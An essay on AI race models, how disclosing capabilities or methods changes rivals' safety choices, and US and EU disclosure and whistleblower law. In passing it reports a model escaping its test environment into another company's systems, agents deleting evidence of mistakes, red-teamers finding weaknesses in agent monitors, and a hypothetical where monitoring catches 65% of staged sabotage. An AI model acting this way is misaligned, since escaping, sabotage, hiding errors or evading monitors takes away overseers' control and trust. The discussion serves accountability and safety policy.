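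*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave when they can see a rival's position. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback. In an analysis of 338 participants, an unsafe choice by the opponent almost doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round.

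Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, which casts doubt on the idea that a wide, visible gap makes the trailing player more cautious. But this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers looked for it after their planned comparisons had found nothing. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a shared disaster would affect everyone. Players in every group could see their opponent's position, so the experiment can't show what disclosure changes.

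### A level and a method

In these models, a rival learns from a disclosure, such as a benchmark score, how capable a team is but not how it became so. Publishing source code or a training technique would reveal the team's methods. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness as having several dimensions, including source code, scientific ideas, safety techniques and capabilities.

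In the race with the wide gap, revealing that the teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 reduces the risk from 40% to 20% by changing what the teams believe about the gap. If the leader also publishes its method and the rival uses it to reach 0.85, the gap itself shrinks to 0.05 and the risk rises to 90%.

Bostrom expects openness about science and code to make the race closer for this reason, leaving the leader less room to pause. If making an AI safe took six more months, a developer with a three-month lead couldn't do that work without falling behind. Openness about capabilities would help governments and others prepare, though he says it might also intensify the race. Openness about safety techniques seems clearly good to him, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

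Sharing a method can also reduce risk if it makes rivals less hostile. In the narrow race, the leader could take full precautions if enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.05. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only for some gaps between the two.

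The line between level and method isn't sharp, because a rival who learns that something is possible has a better idea where to look. Haotian Ding (2026) writes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI didn't need details of the method to decide that the problem was worth the effort. Anthropic's reason for its redactions therefore partly applies to levels as well as methods.

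### Wrong and selective information

The models assume that disclosed capabilities are accurate, but benchmark scores often aren't. In the example, the effect depends heavily on the direction of the error. If the rival's true capability is 0.5 but an inflated score puts it at 0.85, the leader unnecessarily cuts its safety to 0.1, and the risk is 90% instead of 20%.

Underestimating the rival can make the race safer. Suppose the rival is really at 0.85, but the leader thinks it is at 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the rival knows this, it can win with a safety level just under 0.75, for a risk of about 25%. The risk would be 90% if both knew the truth. So in a close race, a developer that exaggerates its scores may do more harm than one that says nothing.

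Developers also choose what to disclose. Ding models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a danger and can warn the public without revealing its methods or scores. In the model, advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so a warning suggests to a rival that it may be falling behind. But advanced laboratories lose more if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

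In one numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the sender is more than 60% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory had to publish, the rival would always speed up. When publication is voluntary, 18% of the advanced laboratories and 28% of the others issue a warning. Advanced laboratories then account for exactly 60% of the warnings, which is the rival's threshold, and the rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings. If laboratories can also warn defenders in confidence, the rival speeds up after only 8% of the public warnings.

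The numbers are invented, but the model shows that a disclosure can speed up a rival and still reduce overall risk. A laboratory that would itself suffer from an accident, and gets no outside reward for warning others, warns them only if it expects the defenders' response to reduce the risk by more than a faster rival would increase it.

### Investors and governments

Neither static model includes investors. If a high score attracts money, the leader can buy more computing power and widen the gap, which in the example would make the race safer. If the same score prompts a rival's backers to invest more, the gap may close. In either case, disclosure would change capabilities as well as beliefs, which these models don't allow.

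*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less likely to be catastrophic depends on the size of the market. If the market is above a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

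A government could reduce the risk by setting a minimum safety level. If it required at least 0.8 from both teams in the narrow race, the leader could choose 0.85, because the rival would have to go below 0.8 to overtake it. The risk would then fall from 90% to 15%. To enforce the rule, the government would have to measure safety, which is harder than counting solved tasks.

Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities helps a government see when to intervene and may make it more likely to take over a leading project. Openness about science and code has the opposite effect, because it spreads development across more groups and countries. A developer might therefore welcome or fear the same disclosure, depending on what it expects its government to do.

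### What a model can settle

These models show that rivals who know each other's capability do not always become more careful or always become more reckless, since one consistent counterexample is enough to refute either claim. The effect in a particular case would depend on facts the models identify, such as the size of the gap and whether rivals can respond before it grows.

Race models can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, or to determine whether a particular disclosure by an AI developer would be dangerous. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for AI companies, and plausible changes in either can reverse the result. The static models also assume one winner and one decisive moment. So far, several developers have launched competing AI models within days of each other and all have stayed in business, so coming second has hurt developers much less than the race models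 assume. That could change if one developer's AI began to improve itself much faster than the others.

Real cases are hard to interpret without knowing what a rival had already planned. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gave selected users access to its cybersecurity tools. But OpenAI had been running that programme since February, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Finding out would require OpenAI's plans from before the warning, which are internal data.

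## Who should disclose internal results, and to whom

Race models cover only how a disclosure affects rivals. A developer deciding whether to release an internal result also has obligations to its investors, its staff and the people its model could harm, and these obligations often conflict.

### Four claims in conflict

People have a strong claim to know about a danger that someone else is creating for them, because otherwise they can't prepare for it or object. With AI, the danger can begin before a model goes on sale. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A warning at launch would have come too late for Hugging Face to prepare.

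However, most people can't do anything with such a result, and a few can use it to do harm. If a developer announces that its model can break into hospital computers, hospitals learn that they should update their software, but criminals also learn which model to get. That is a reason to tell hospitals and a regulator first. It doesn't justify withholding results that wouldn't help an attacker, such as the share of a company's research that AI now does.

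Developers want confidentiality partly because they pay for their tests and rivals could use the results for free. They can also argue that if a company had to publish every bad result, it could protect itself by running fewer tests or writing less down, and then nobody would learn of the danger. A law can reduce this problem by requiring companies to run the tests as well as publish the results. A company weakens its claim to secrecy when it makes public statements about safety. If it tells customers that a model is safe while holding evidence that it isn't, it is misleading people who rely on its word.

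An employee who knows of such evidence has usually promised to keep it secret. That promise protects more than the company's profits. If staff often leaked safety results, companies would show the results to fewer people, and fewer people would notice a problem. An employee may also lack some of the relevant facts. But a promise of secrecy can't oblige anyone to help hide a serious danger to others, and it is less morally binding if the company used financial pressure to get it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

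The last argument against disclosure is that it helps rivals. As the race models show, news of a developer's capability can make its rivals more careful or less so, and a published method can close the gap between them. The argument is therefore strong for training techniques but much weaker for safety results. Developers also have a motive to exaggerate it, since secrecy protects them from criticism as well as competition.

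### What each recipient could do with a result

Suppose a company finds that its agents complete 60% of a set of research tasks without help, up from 30% six months earlier. It then has four kinds of information it could disclose: the level (60%), the trend (the rise from 30%), the method (the training technique that produced the rise), and the raw data (the run records). Each is useful to different people, so the company can decide separately who should see each one. The table gives one reasonable division.

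| Recipient | Level | Trend | Method | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Yes, with test conditions and error margins | Yes | Safety methods | Tasks no longer in use |
| A regulator | Yes | Yes | When a safety claim depends on it | On request |
| An independent evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes, in confidence | Yes, in confidence |
| Rival developers | Dangerous capabilities | Seldom | Safety methods | Evidence from accidents |

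The public can use levels and trends to check what a company says about itself. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that developers should disclose dangerous capabilities and explain how they decide whether to build larger models. It said they need not disclose everything about a model, because openness can conflict with security. In its advice to the US government that year, METR also recommended measuring how far the leading developers had automated their research.

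*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of a July 2025 workshop on such measurements, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It identifies the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one as especially easy to collect data on. A company could disclose a four-month gap without revealing any technique, although a rival might speed up if it learned that it was further behind than it thought.

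When publication is voluntary, companies may share information selectively to attract investment, as Toner and colleagues note. If every developer had to publish the same few measures on fixed dates, readers would notice if a developer left one out. The measures could come from GovAI's indicators.

A regulator can receive details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging in public, and it can compare companies with one another. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with detailed reports for the government and more general ones for the public. They also warn that strict legal duties could backfire. Some workshop participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information with officials informally, and a legal duty might lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to send. The law might also specify measures that soon go out of date. But informal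 sharing is voluntary, so a company can stop when the news is bad. If the law required only a short list of measures, which the regulator could revise, companies could still discuss everything else with officials informally.

Confidential reports also leave the public unable to tell whether the regulator has understood a warning or acted on it. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing how many warnings it received and what it did about them.

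An independent evaluator needs the most detail, because its job is to check whether the company's own results are right. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. The companies' scores for their monitoring systems could not have revealed these weaknesses.

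The evaluator may depend on the companies it examines. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access to models and free tokens. An evaluator can also reach a conclusion but be unable to publish the reasons, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. Sharing secrets also creates a security risk, because attackers can then steal them from the evaluator as well as from the company. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later searched its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

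Rival developers can use a warning to protect their own customers. If one company finds that its agents delete evidence of their mistakes, others can check whether theirs do the same, then change their safeguards and emergency plans. They don't need to know the technique that made the agents more capable. Sharing release dates or prices would not improve safety and could break competition law.

### What the law requires about capability results

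California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from one of a few causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control.

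When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to publish benchmark scores or the data behind the assessments. It may remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years.

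Different rules apply to models that a company uses internally. The law requires the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how to file these summaries confidentially. Three months is a long time in this field. Anthropic estimated that the share of its own research work that Claude led rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months.

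An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the public reports to include assessments of internal use. Late changes removed that requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The reports to the state are also exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The amendment replaced the earlier text entirely, so summaries of the 2025 bill can be misleading. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use and how they use outside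 assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would add outside checks on whether developers comply.

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. The report includes evaluation results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A regulator can check the samples for some of the grading errors and shortcuts that a score doesn't show. Developers publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also contrasts Europe's reports to regulators with California's published ones.

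| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Results for the public | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Summary of risk assessments and their results | Confidential summary to the state |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| EU code | Applies to developers that signed | Summary, if needed to address the risk | May not reach use outside the EU |

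The EU has less reach over internal use. Toner and colleagues point out that the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. They also found that SB 53 and the code reveal little about how far developers have automated AI research. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish measures of their research pace, such as the speed-up figures in Anthropic's private risk report, and a faster pace isn't in itself a catastrophic risk under the law's definition.

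Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. A House bill proposed in June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more recent proposals. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, but most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. The other two would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The auditors' contracts will matter, because an auditor that needs the company's permission to publish can't do much to correct a misleading public claim.

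### Whistleblowers and trade secrets

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but fewer than its publicity suggested (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Its special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from this protection. A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't protect a report to a journalist or to an evaluator such as METR.

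SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this limit, but it does not apply when a covered employee reasonably believes the company has broken the act itself. The act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, so an employee can report such a statement without having to show that a disaster is likely. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

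Other employees have to rely on more general laws. California protects workers in any industry who report suspected violations of law to the government. New York's labour law also protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger is imminent.

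No US federal whistleblower law is designed for employees of AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) page showed it still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still working on that bill in early December, so the protections are not yet law.

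The federal bill would protect employees who tell Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers about a "substantial and specific" danger. A worker whose employer retaliated could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. The bill would also cover contractors, whom California left out. Sayidali and colleagues point to a June 2024 open letter to explain why the standard matters. In it, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

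A whistleblower may also face a claim for revealing trade secrets. US law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished test result can qualify. But under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to remove this immunity.

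The exception is narrow. It doesn't cover posts on social media or excuse breaking into a computer to get evidence. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. It protects against trade-secret claims but not dismissal, for which a whistleblower needs the protection of an employment law.

Even under good laws, retaliation can be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may keep quiet either way.

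### Four ways a result gets out

A whistleblower reveals a danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, and ideally reveals no more than that person needs. A careless exposure is unintentional, as when an employee leaves a folder of test results on an open web server. A thief takes information without permission, usually to use or sell it. In a commercial leak, an insider releases a result for business advantage, perhaps to raise a share price or make a competitor's launch look weak.

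One release can fit more than one of these descriptions. An employee who sends the results of a failed safety test to the attorney general is a whistleblower, but copying the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) to sell them would be theft. Outsiders often can't tell which description applies, as with the reports about Meta's Avocado model.

The source's motive mainly helps readers judge what a leak may be missing. Someone trying to hurt a company will leave out its good results, while someone who carelessly exposes a folder may release everything in it, good and bad, though much of it may be out of date. Motive doesn't determine whether a result is true, since a thief can publish an accurate score and a sincere whistleblower can misread one.

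### Who may use what comes out

Whether research on leaked data is ethical depends on its public benefit, its potential harm, whether the people concerned consented, whether the researcher could learn the same thing another way, and whether anyone can verify the data. These considerations still apply when the data is already online, because a new article or dataset can spread it much further.

Consent is almost always missing, but this matters more for employees and customers than for the company. A company has no private life to protect, and its objection to publishing an embarrassing score carries little weight if the public benefits. But run records may contain an employee's messages or a customer's code, and those people have done nothing to justify the exposure. Researchers should remove such material before analysing the rest, and shouldn't republish the full records just so others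 can check their work.

The Avocado leak did little harm and brought little public benefit, since people soon learned more from independent tests. The case for publishing a leaked result would be much stronger if it showed that a model already in use evades its developer's oversight, because outsiders couldn't easily discover this themselves. A false alarm could also do more damage, so such a result would need more careful checking, of the kind that the supposed DeepSeek V4 scores failed.

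Journalists have considerable legal freedom in the United States. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because the subject was of public concern and the host had played no part in the recording. A reporter who only receives a result is therefore legally safer than one who helps someone break into a server. But the Court left open whether the same protection would apply to trade secrets, so neither reporter can assume that the law allows them to publish a training technique, which the public seldom needs.

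Researchers usually don't need the leaked file. If a leak suggests that a model cheats on a certain kind of task, they can write similar tasks and test the public version on them. Others could then check their results, which wouldn't depend on the leaker's honesty. If the model isn't public, researchers can analyse the leaked scores but should state what they couldn't confirm.

Rivals have the weakest case for seeing internal results, because they would mostly use them for profit. Under US trade-secret law, a company can be liable for using a secret if it knew or should have known that someone had obtained it improperly. It may still read press coverage, test products it can lawfully use, and discover the same technique independently. If a leak reveals a safety flaw that its own models might share, it can responsibly check for that flaw, but it would be irresponsible to ask the leaker for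 more files.

### A safety claim and a contrary result

A large developer in California might say on its website that its monitoring software catches 95% of its agents' sabotage attempts. An employee might then test the software on 60 staged attempts by the newest internal model and find that it catches only 39, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 77%, so chance couldn't explain the difference. But the published test might have used an older model or easier attempts, and the claim might have been true when the company made it.

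If possible, the employee should first rerun the old attempts with the new model. If the software still catches 95% of them, the newer attempts are probably harder, and the website's claim is incomplete rather than wrong. If the rate falls to 65% again, the new model is probably better at evading the software, and anyone who relies on the website misjudges the company's current risk.

The next step is normally to tell a manager in writing. The company may correct the claim or have a good explanation. If it does neither, the report still matters legally, because a company that knows about the 65% can hardly claim to keep publishing the 95% in good faith. The employee might reasonably skip this step if there are signs that the company would destroy the records.

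If the company leaves the claim unchanged, the employee can report it to the attorney general. SB 53 should protect the report, because testing the monitoring software is part of managing serious safety risks and the employee has reason to suspect a misleading statement. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law but doesn't have to prove it, even if the company argues that a missed sabotage attempt is far from a catastrophe. A contractor who ran the same tests would lack SB 53's protection from retaliation, though the federal trade-secret exception would still apply.

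The report should include both percentages, the number of attempts, the model versions, the dates and a copy of the website's claim. It doesn't need to describe the successful sabotage attempts, because those details could help an attacker and the attorney general can ask for them later. Before sending anything, the employee can show the evidence to a lawyer in confidence under the same trade-secret exception.

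The attorney general may do nothing, or may act without telling the employee, who could wait months without learning whether anyone had read the warning. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, the attorney general must publish a yearly report on such disclosures starting in 2027, but only with anonymous, combined figures.

Going to a journalist at that point could get the employee fired and sued. It could still be morally justified if the danger is serious, the company is still using the model, and the people with the power to act have had a fair chance to do so. The two percentages and the size of the test would be enough to correct the public claim. The journalist should confirm them with a second person who has seen the results and ask the company which model its 95% refers to. After the story appears, a rival could test its own monitoring software for the same weakness without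 seeing any of the company's files.

The choice is harder when the public claim is accurate but gives the wrong impression, as with Anthropic's August statement about the pace of its research. An employee objecting to that wording would have had a much weaker legal case than one with the 65% result, since a court might well have found the statement reasonable. METR, which had permission to see the private figures, could criticise the wording in public, which would have been risky for an employee.
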